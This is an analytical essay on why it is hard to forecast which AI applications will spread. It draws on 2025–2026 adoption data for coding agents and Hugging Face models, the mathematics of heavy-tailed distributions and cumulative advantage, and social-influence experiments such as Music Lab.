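# Limits on forecasting which AI applications will take off and spread

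## What is being forecast, and the argument that it cannot be forecast well

Forecasts of the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how many people and organisations will use AI, for what purposes and through which products. Companies and investors want these forecasts. Governments and safety researchers want them too, because the harm a technology does depends partly on who uses it and how.

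Research on cultural markets gives some reason to doubt forecasts of which AI applications will take off. A few songs, films and online posts get most of the success, and even specialists struggle to pick them beforehand. This is partly because people choose what others have chosen, so a small early lead, perhaps an accidental one, can grow into a large one. If AI products spread in the same way, some of what forecasters want to know about them may be unpredictable however much data they collect.

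### From a model to its users

The phrase "AI is spreading" can refer to several things, which can move at quite different speeds. A *model* is a trained program, such as a large language model, which takes in text and produces more of it. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as find and fix a bug in software. An *AI application* is a product or distinct use that someone builds on a model. *Deployment* is the release of an application to real users, and *adoption* is the number or share of people or organisations that use it over a stated period.

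The EU's AI Act also separates models from what people build on them. Under recital 97 (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The boundary is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that terms coined for older kinds of software fit today's language models badly, even though regulators want to give model providers and system providers different duties.

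Coding agents show why definitions matter. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes them as highly autonomous tools that can turn a developer's description of a task into a complete set of proposed changes. Earlier tools mostly suggested the next few lines of code. The European Commission treats an AI agent as typically both a model and a system, because it contains a general-purpose model and has an interface that makes it a system.

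In January 2026 the software company JetBrains surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers. Its report, *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), found that 28% used the ChatGPT chatbot for coding at work and 3% used Codex, a coding agent. OpenAI makes both products on its own models, so most of the gap must come from the products and their circumstances. OpenAI had already released Codex, so deployment was not the obstacle, but only 27% of developers had heard of it.

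Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this last distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that adoption "is about software use, not availability". A company can release a product to the whole world in a day, but people still have to change their habits before it does much for them. Use can also be measured in different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, and add that this amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Forecasts of the number of users and of the hours they spend could therefore both be right and leave very different impressions.

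### Total, category, product

The question "how fast will AI spread?" has at least three readings, and the answers differ in how steady they look.

The broadest forecasts concern total AI use. UN News (2026) reported in July that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%. The figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to a report on Microsoft's data by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps but leaves out AI features inside other software, so it excludes people who use AI only through an office program.

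A narrower target is the use of a category, such as coding agents of any make. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used them at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. Studies that count projects rather than people give lower figures. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. By April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, put the share at 26–33% among older projects and 72–76% among projects started since late August 2025. They acknowledge that their filter, which requires at least 100 commits (recorded changes), may favour projects that agents helped to write. They also suspect that much agent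 activity leaves no trace, which would make the true share higher. These measures of the same category, all taken within ten months, range from 15% to 90%.

The narrowest target is the success of one product. Here are JetBrains' figures for the share of professional developers using each tool at work.

| Product | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
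| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |

The columns come from two different surveys, so small differences mean little, and JetBrains sells competing tools. But the large changes are hard to dismiss, because Robbes and colleagues' traces, which don't rely on self-reports, also show Claude Code far ahead in new projects. The products' ranking changed while overall adoption had almost no room to grow, since 90% of developers were already using at least one AI tool for work in January.

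### Before the start, or after it

When a forecast is made matters as much as what it targets. An *ex-ante forecast* is made before a product starts to spread, from properties of the product and its setting. A *forecast from early data* uses the adoption that has already happened. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, call the use of early data "peeking". In their example, a film's opening-weekend takings are a good guide to its total takings, which helps a studio adjust its marketing but not make a successful film in the first place. They say peeking works because of *cumulative advantage*, in which being ahead raises the chance of gaining more. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, add that peeking subtly changes the question from which features account for success to which items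 will keep spreading.

Someone forecasting Claude Code's adoption in advance would have known the model's test scores, the price, the maker's reputation and the state of the competition. By January 2026, they could also have seen that the share of developers using it had risen from roughly 3% in April–June 2025 to 18%, which made further growth a sensible guess. The same survey was less useful for forecasting Codex, whose share was 3% in January and grew fivefold by the summer.

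The usual score for such forecasts is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that predicts the average outcome for every item scores 0.

### Who relies on these forecasts

Risk analysts need to forecast which AI applications will spread, because the number of people harmed depends on how many use them. If an application harms one user in a thousand, it harms 50 people when it has 50,000 users and 50,000 people when it has 50 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment, so estimating them in advance requires some view of what will become widespread. Testing the models is not enough to form that view because, according to the same report, results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk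 in the real world.

Legislators rely on forecasts of which AI uses will matter when they single out certain uses for strict regulation, as the EU AI Act does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, in which acting early may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

### The argument

The case against relying on such forecasts runs as follows.

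1. Success in cultural markets has a *heavy-tailed distribution*, meaning that a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. Chance partly decides which items these are, and early popularity amplifies the chance. Perfect knowledge of the products would therefore still leave much unforeseen.
2. AI applications spread by similar mechanisms, and nobody imagines some of their uses in advance.
3. So forecasts of which applications will spread have a low ceiling, even if totals and capabilities are more regular.
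4. Risk estimates and laws depend on forecasts of which applications will spread.
5. So people should build risk estimates and laws to work without them.

**Premise 1** has an exact form, which Martin and colleagues supply. Let S be an item's success, and let Q be its "skill", a deliberately broad word for quality, appeal and fit with the moment. Everything else is "luck". A forecaster who knew Q perfectly would predict, for each item, the average success of items with that Q, and would score

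R² = 1 − E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S).

The numerator is the average spread in success among items of equal skill, and the denominator is the spread among all items. If equally good songs always did equally well, the fraction would be 0 and the perfectly informed forecaster would score 1. The fraction would be 1 and the score 0 if equally good songs varied in success as much as songs in general, and neither more data nor a better method could raise that score. *Inherent unpredictability* is the variation in success that a forecaster can't predict even when they know everything knowable beforehand.

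The best-known evidence that chance plays a large role in which products succeed comes from the Music Lab experiments, in which separate audiences given the same songs made different ones popular. This claim would be false if reruns of a market kept producing the same hits, or if well-informed forecasts made in advance regularly scored close to a perfect 1. A run of bad forecasts would not prove it, because the forecasters may have had poor data or models.

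**Premise 2** combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that *social influence*, in which knowing what others chose affects a person's own choice, works much the same way for AI applications as for songs. This would be false if users mostly tested the tools, kept the one that performed best and switched easily when a better one arrived. JetBrains interpreted its January figures roughly this way, concluding that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in". But we cannot tell from its surveys whether developers moved to Claude Code after comparing it with Copilot or because their colleagues had moved.

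The other claim is that important uses come as a surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor give the small example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. This is weaker evidence than an unforeseen product would be, because it shows only a known product being used in an unforeseen way. The claim would be false if lists people made before a model's release contained nearly all the uses that later grew large.

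The inference to **premise 3** needs a further argument that some unpredictability implies a low ceiling on forecast accuracy. A market could involve plenty of luck and still allow forecasts good enough for the purpose. Hofman and colleagues stress that no single figure describes how predictable people are. In one study, mobile phone users were in their most-visited location 70% of the time in any given hour, while the difficulty of predicting a film's revenue depends heavily on whether the forecast is made a week or a year ahead. Premise 3 would be false if forecasts of individual AI applications, made in advance and scored over many products including the failures, did well. Its concession about totals and capabilities could also be wrong. If those proved as erratic as products, the case against forecasting would be broader than the argument supposes.

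The meaning of "depend" in **premise 4** matters a great deal, because only some questions about risk and law require a forecast of which particular applications will spread. An analyst who wants to know how much of the world's software AI will write needs a forecast for coding agents as a category, regardless of whether Copilot or Claude Code leads. An analyst who fears that a flaw in one agent could reach two-fifths of the world's developers needs to know which agent that will be. Similarly, a law that covers every automated decision on a loan application works whichever company sells the software, but a legislator who lists particular uses has to guess which ones belong on the list. So the premise would be false if risk estimates depended mainly on what models can do or on total use, or if laws mostly applied to harms and decisions whatever the application. Narayanan and Kapoor give a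 reason to think the premise is at least partly true of risk, since they hold that both benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment rather than from development.

**Premise 5** is a recommendation, and it could be wrong even if the earlier premises were true. Hofman and colleagues suggest that where the best forecast is already near its limit, researchers might do better to devise interventions that do not rely on accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, favoring resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. But a weak forecast can still be better than none, just as an insurer profits from knowing slightly more about each customer than the average for all customers. The recommendation would be wrong if measures designed to work without forecasts cost more, or protected fewer people, than measures based on mediocre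 forecasts. It would also be much weaker if forecasts from early data usually arrived in time to act on them.

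## Heavy-tailed success, and why inequality alone does not prevent forecasting

The first premise of the argument makes one claim about inequality and another about chance. A market can be extremely unequal and still perfectly predictable, but people often take inequality as evidence of chance because the markets that surprise forecasters, such as film and music, are also very unequal.

### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

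Some quantities, such as adult height, have a typical value. Even the most extreme heights differ from the average by only about a factor of two, according to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). City size has no such typical value. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but that average is not useful because so many Americans live in vastly larger places.

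Write P(X > x) for the share of items whose success exceeds x. A distribution has a heavy tail if this share falls more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential curve. The standard example is the *Pareto distribution*, also known as a *power law*:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest possible value, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly large values become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the main results, using an exponent that is one higher than α. In terms of α they are:

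- the median is m × 2^(1/α);
- the mean is m × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise;
- the top fraction p of items holds p^((α − 1)/α) of the total.

Suppose α = 1.2 and m = 1, which might stand for a thousand users. The median is then about 1.8 and the mean is 6. About 12% of items (6^(−1.2)) exceed the mean, and the top 1% account for about 46% of the total (0.01^(1/6)).

A forecaster who estimates that mean from a few past products will usually guess too low. About 90% of samples of ten contain nothing from the top 1%, and the items in those samples average 3.2, roughly half the true mean. The other samples contain at least one product from the top 1% and average about 32. Collecting more data improves the estimate very slowly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13 it takes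 10^14 observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations would from a normal distribution. The size of the biggest hit also depends on the number of products, n. By Newman's formula, it grows roughly as n^(1/α), so a market with ten times as many products would have a biggest hit about 6.8 times as large.

Any single-number forecast does badly here. A forecast of 6, the mean, is too high for 88% of products. A forecast of 1.8, the median, is too high as often as it is too low, but over 1,000 products such forecasts add up to about 1,800, when the expected total is 6,000. A forecast is more informative if it gives probabilities, such as a 5% chance of passing 12 and a 1% chance of passing 46. In *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast the popularity of new AI models this way because two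 releases with similar early signals may end up very different in size.

The tail also affects scoring. If α is 2 or less, Var(S) in the formula for R² is infinite, and in a real sample the few largest hits determine nearly all of the measured variance. Scoring forecasts of the logarithm of success avoids this problem, but the same forecasts can then get quite different R² scores for users and for the logarithm of users.

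### Telling a power law from a lognormal

The main alternative to the power law is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of success follows the normal bell curve. It also has a heavy tail. Here is the Pareto distribution from the example beside a lognormal with the same median and mean.

| | Pareto (α = 1.2) | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Items above the mean | 12% | 22% |
| Share of the total held by the top 1% | 46% | 22% |
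| Of items above 6, share also above 12 | 44% | 51% |
| Of items above 1,000, share also above 2,000 | 44% | 14% |

In a Pareto distribution, an item that has passed a given level has the same chance of being above double that level however high the level is, while in a lognormal distribution that chance shrinks as the level rises. The two can therefore look similar among ordinary successes but differ greatly among the largest, where there are the fewest observations. In this example, an item's chance of passing 1,000 is about 1 in 4,000 under the Pareto and 1 in 41,000 under the lognormal.

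Researchers have often claimed a power law because their data formed a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues argue that this isn't enough evidence, and that the usual way of fitting the line gives unreliable exponents. They propose estimating the exponent and the point where the power law begins, testing how well the curve fits, and then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution. They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws, and found that some were consistent with a power law but ruled it out for others.

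The evidence for cultural goods is limited. Newman estimates a tail exponent of about 2.5 for sales of American books between 1895 and 1965, but only for the 633 books that sold at least two million copies, and their sales span little more than a factor of ten. Newman also estimates an exponent of 1.4 for website visits by 60,000 internet users on one day in 1997, but says two different power laws may fit those data better than one.

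### Unequal and fully predictable

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how a market can be very unequal without any luck. He assumed that a worse performer is a poor substitute for a better one, since several mediocre concerts do not add up to a great one. He also assumed that performers can serve a large audience without a proportionate rise in cost, for example through recordings, and that everyone knows how good each performer is.

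In a simplified version, a listener pays a price p for a performance and also gives up time worth s. Listeners care about what they give up per unit of quality z, which is (p + s)/z. Competition pushes this to the same value v for every performer who finds an audience, so p = vz − s. If v = 1 and s = 9, a performer of quality 10 can charge 1 and a performer of quality 11 can charge 2. If serving an audience of size a costs a²/2, profit is pa − a²/2. This is greatest when a = p, so revenue is p². The performer who is 10% better therefore earns four times as much, and anyone who knows z can forecast this exactly.

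A full Pareto distribution can also arise without any luck. Let quality q follow an exponential distribution with rate 1.2, and let success equal e^q. Success then has the same distribution as in the worked example, with 46% of the total going to the top 1%, but a forecaster who knows q can predict it perfectly. If a lottery assigned the same successes regardless of quality, inequality would be identical, but knowing q would not help predict success. The R² for predicting the logarithm of success from q would be 1 in the first market and 0 in the lottery. Sales figures from a single market are therefore not enough to determine how much success there depends on luck. Cumulative advantage also produces heavy tails, and in that case luck does play a part.

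Inequality alone does not prevent forecasting, though Taleb and colleagues appear to disagree. They call variables with a tail exponent of 1 or less "simply not forecastable" and suggest treating anything up to 2.5 the same way in practice. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, repeats the rule in a subsection by Cirillo. The argument behind the rule concerns the mean of the whole distribution, estimated from past observations. It therefore applies to a forecaster who knows only which market a new product belongs to, not to one who can observe what makes products succeed.

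Still, inequality makes forecasting harder. In the superstar example, a critic who mistakes a quality of 11 for 10 underestimates quality by 9% but revenue by a factor of four. If AI applications worked like this, forecasters would need very precise measures of quality, and tests before deployment are not reliable enough to provide them.

### How unequal AI use is

Some of the most detailed public figures are download counts from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In the worked example, the top 0.01% would hold only about 22%. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports even greater concentration, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80% of downloads.

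Hugging Face estimated that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research put the share at 85.6% in August. The two estimates must differ in which models they include or how they count downloads, because growth in the number of models can't explain the gap. That number rose from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, and even if every new model had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%.

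It is less clear than some descriptions suggest that these downloads follow a power law. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* likens them to the "80-20 rule", and Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, calls the 3,000 most-downloaded models "power-law-like". Neither description amounts to the test that Clauset and colleagues propose, but Friedman's figures for July 2026 allow a rough check. If downloads were inversely proportional to rank, as a power law with an exponent of 1 implies, the top 500 models would have 79.1% of the sample's downloads, the top 100 would have 60%, and the top ten would have 34%. The actual shares were 79.1%, 53.4% and 24.8%. A lognormal distribution could produce the shortfall at the top, but one snapshot is not enough to settle which distribution fits better.

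Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots and automated software tests inflate download counts, particularly for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers adds only one download. The report still finds that downloads correlate strongly with all the other available usage data.

Downloads are also very unequal across developers. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba said in August that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google had 418 million in 2026 and Meta had 227 million. But the leaders change. Hugging Face reports that its most-liked models went within a year from mainly Meta's Llama family to an international mix headed by China's DeepSeek-R1. A forecaster could have been fairly confident that a few models would dominate without knowing which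 ones.

Popularity on Hugging Face is not purely random, however. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, trained a classifier on 31 features of 66,909 models, such as the length of their documentation and the size of their files. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. The researchers measured features and downloads on the same day, so this isn't a forecast made in advance. Better documentation may partly result from popularity, because developers have more reason to improve the documentation of a model that people already use. The researchers also left out the models between the two groups, which made the task easier. And the result doesn't show that a classifier could pick out the top 0.01% of models, which account for half the downloads.

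Makers of finished applications rarely publish comparable counts. In JetBrains' latest survey, the leading coding agent had less than double the runner-up's share of developers. That gap looks much smaller than those on Hugging Face, but comparing a few well-known products leaves out those that hardly anyone uses.

Better data exist on how people use one company's products. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) sorts samples of conversations with its model Claude into work tasks. The November 2025 sample contained more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot. That share fell to 19% in February 2026. On the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, the share of the top ten rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

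In an earlier edition, Anthropic called concentration in a few places and tasks a hallmark of early adoption, which suggests that concentration should fade as a technology spreads. It has fallen in the chatbot but not in the API. Even its fall in the chatbot has several causes, including coding work that moved to the API, student holidays and an influx of casual users. The measure also depends on how finely tasks are divided. A later edition, covering the spring of 2026, sorts conversations into just over 30 kinds of output, and the top three (explanations, documents and guidance) make up 43% of conversations. Because the categories differ, that figure can't extend the earlier series.

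### Supply and adoption

Many AI products can be released without attracting many users. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported in October that the music streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Such tracks drew 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, and if that proportion still held, genuine listening to these tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

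The contrast somewhat overstates listeners' indifference. The uploads are all new, while the streams cover Deezer's entire catalogue, including decades of older music. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, two of the ways listeners discover new songs.

AI music looks much more widespread when measured by how many people have any of it in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Most may not have known it, since 74% of the streaming users in the accompanying survey thought their playlists contained none. A forecast of how many people will adopt AI music therefore has to specify whether unknowingly saving one track counts as adoption.

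## How early popularity makes success unpredictable

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the *Pólya urn*. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If each draw represents a customer's choice and each colour a product, the probability that a customer picks a product equals its current share of the balls. Neither product is better, so any gap in their popularity is due to chance.

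The draws red, red, blue have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds also have probability 1/12 each, so the chance of two reds in three draws is 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. In general, after n draws every possible number of reds has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The final share of red is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

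Forecasts improve quickly once the draws begin. If k of the first n balls drawn were red, the expected final share of red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 draws with 8 red, that is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 100 draws with 80 red, it is 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best forecast has an R² of n/(n + 2) after n draws, which is 0 before the first draw, 0.83 after 10 draws and 0.98 after 100.

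Unequal starting numbers of balls can represent a difference in quality. With three red balls and one blue, red's final share averages 75%, but blue still finishes ahead in one run out of eight. Starting with more balls weakens the influence of early draws. With ten of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is 0.11, compared with 0.29 for one of each. So cumulative advantage can produce a lot of unpredictability or very little, depending on how much weight people give to popularity compared with their own preferences.

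Neither one market's final sales figures nor a full record of its purchases in order is enough to measure that weight. Suppose each customer picks red with a fixed probability p, whatever earlier customers chose, and p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, explain that this model produces every possible sequence of choices with the same probability as the urn does, so no statistical test on the sequences can tell the two apart. They prove that every model in which lasting hidden differences drive success has an equivalent in which success comes only from earlier success. But the two would behave differently if someone could run the market again with the same products. A product with a fixed appeal would get about the same share each time, whereas its share would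 vary under the urn model.

### Lock-in between competing technologies

In the urn model, the trailing product keeps attracting some customers. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) models a process that is harsher for the trailing product, because each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

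Suppose that two technologies, A and B, compete, and that each new adopter is equally likely to prefer either one. People value their favourite 9.5 points more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. While neither technology leads by ten adopters, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead is equally likely to move up or down by one with each arrival. Once A leads by ten, even people who prefer B get more from choosing A, so everyone who arrives later chooses A. The same holds for B. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, Arthur proved that the market eventually reaches such a point. With these numbers, it takes 100 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and one that gets five adopters ahead has a 75% chance.

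The technology that serves people worse can still win. If A's supporters prefer it by 9.5 points and B's supporters prefer theirs by only 4.5, people are better off on average when everyone ends up with A. But B wins one time in three, because a run of early arrivals who prefer B can give it a lead of ten. Arthur concluded that the outcome may be inefficient, that the usual knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict it, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily change it.

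Whether this happens in real markets is disputed. The usual example has been the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985 as far inferior to August Dvorak's rival layout. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis examined typing experiments and other records and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. They also reject the claim that VHS video recorders beat a superior rival, Betamax. In an account quoted by Dr. Dobb's, they say that Betamax had a two-year head start, but VHS overtook it very quickly because VHS offered most consumers a better set of features.

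In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret those choices once they know more. But they doubt that markets often get stuck with a product when people know of a better one and could feasibly switch, because those who would gain have a reason to arrange the change.

This is a strong objection to the claim that markets choose badly, but a weaker one to the claim that they are unpredictable. If several products are about equally good, the market can choose well and the winner can still be hard to predict. Liebowitz and Margolis say that if VHS and Betamax had been basically identical, a theory that the most efficient product wins could not have predicted which would win. Their cases do suggest that a clear difference in quality is useful for forecasting even when the weaker product has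 a head start.

### The Music Lab experiments

Historical cases like these happen only once, so there is no way to check whether Betamax would have won on another run. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by building a market they could run several times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Two experts on popular music recognised none of the bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

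About a fifth of the participants chose independently, seeing only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, similar people and download counts of zero, so any differences between them had to come from chance and the way social influence amplified it.

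The experiment was run twice with different strengths of social signal. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most-downloaded song at the top. This change had a large effect on which songs people tried. A given participant had about a 20% chance of playing the currently most popular song in experiment 1 and almost a 50% chance in experiment 2. For a song of middling popularity, the chances were about 7% and 5%.

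The researchers measured a song's success by its market share m, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. For inequality they used the *Gini coefficient*. With S songs, it is

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all ordered pairs of songs) / 2S.

It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has all the downloads. Their measure of unpredictability compares the same song in different worlds:

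uᵢ = the average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k.

If a song got 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair would be 4 percentage points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average of uᵢ over all 48 songs. Even without social influence, two groups of 700 people would not make identical choices. The researchers therefore split the independent listeners at random into two groups of about that size, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the average difference between the groups as a baseline.

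Social influence increased inequality in every world. In experiment 1, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 among independent listeners and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In experiment 2, where the signal was stronger, it was 0.19 among independent listeners and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds, so every world was more unequal than any in experiment 1.

Unpredictability was also higher with social influence than without it in both experiments. It was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but Salganik and Watts (2009) acknowledge in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that social influence makes success less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that increasing that influence makes success even less predictable.

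A song's quality still affected its success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality, or at least appeal to this audience, by a song's market share among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs were the least predictable in market share, because a very appealing song could become a big hit or only a moderate one, while songs in the middle varied most in rank. A producer with these results could have rejected the weakest songs with some confidence, but could not have said which of the good ones would become the hit.

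Averaging over many worlds removes much of the luck. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds of experiment 1 had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks across those of experiment 2. Appeal therefore shaped how well a song usually did, but a real market happens only once, so its luck is not averaged out.

Salganik and Watts also estimated how much perfect market research would help. An executive who predicted the same market share, 1/48, for each of the 48 songs in one world of experiment 2 would have a total error of 0.77. Using the songs' shares among independent listeners instead would reduce the error to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%. This probably understates what a good forecaster could do, because the method doesn't account for social influence widening the gaps between songs. A forecaster who knew about this effect could have predicted larger shares for the best songs.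 The 16% figure is also on a different scale from R², so it is weak evidence of the ceiling on prediction in real markets.

### False popularity and a different audience

Music Lab's worlds diverged by chance, but Salganik and Watts (2008) created a false lead on purpose in a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*. After an initial period, they reversed the popularity ranking in two worlds, so that the most-downloaded song appeared last with the smallest count, the least-downloaded song appeared first with the largest, and so on. Later participants added their own downloads to these false counts.

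For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole didn't simply follow the false ranking. The inversion also moved downloads from good songs to bad ones, which weakened the link between appeal and popularity. It reduced the total number of downloads too, leaving people with fewer songs they wanted.

American teenagers may be unusually open to influence, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people who had taken part in an unrelated study. These participants were older, more often male and more international. Their tastes also differed, and the correlation between songs' market shares among independent listeners in the two groups was only 0.37. The repeat had only two social worlds, fewer than the original, but social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable.

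Inequality in the social worlds was about the same as before, but unpredictability seemed lower. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because the new participants listened to more songs (7.2 each in the social worlds, against 3.5 in experiment 2), which made it harder for a good song to go unnoticed. If so, forecasting should be easier in markets where people try many products before choosing.

The results from one audience were almost useless for forecasting the other. Knowing the songs' results in a social world of the new experiment reduced the error in predicting a world of experiment 2 by only 2%. Predicting in the other direction was 3% worse than giving every song an equal share. But knowing the choices of independent listeners from the new audience reduced the error in predicting that audience's social worlds by 38%. The imaginary executive would therefore have learned less from a hit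 in another market than from a survey of the right people. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons "purely suggestive" because they did not design the experiment to make them.

Salganik and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial market was far from a real one. It had 48 songs rather than thousands, no advertising, critics or radio, and no new releases. Participants could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs with one another. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which would make those markets even less predictable. That is plausible but a conjecture, and real markets also run for much longer than these experiments did.

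### Giving real projects a lucky start

Field experiments on working websites avoid some of these problems. In the best-known set, published in 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) summarises the results. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding yet. Of those 100, 70% went on to attract other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects the researchers had funded received an average of 2.49 further donations, and the others received 1.11.

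The same thing happened elsewhere, to varying degrees. On the review site Epinions, the researchers rated some new reviews as "very helpful" and left similar ones alone. Two weeks later, the reviews they had rated had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave awards to a random selection of Wikipedia's most productive editors. Twelve of them later received further awards from other contributors, compared with two editors in the control group.

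In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no initial donor attracted further funding, compared with 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant, although four should have had a larger effect if popularity simply fed on itself. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) also reports that the early donations did not noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goals.

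Petitions showed the weakest effect. In the 2014 study, adding a dozen signatures to new petitions on Change.org raised the average number of later signatures from 1.74 to 2.32, a difference that could easily have been chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own on economic inequality, giving each 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 later signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more later signature.

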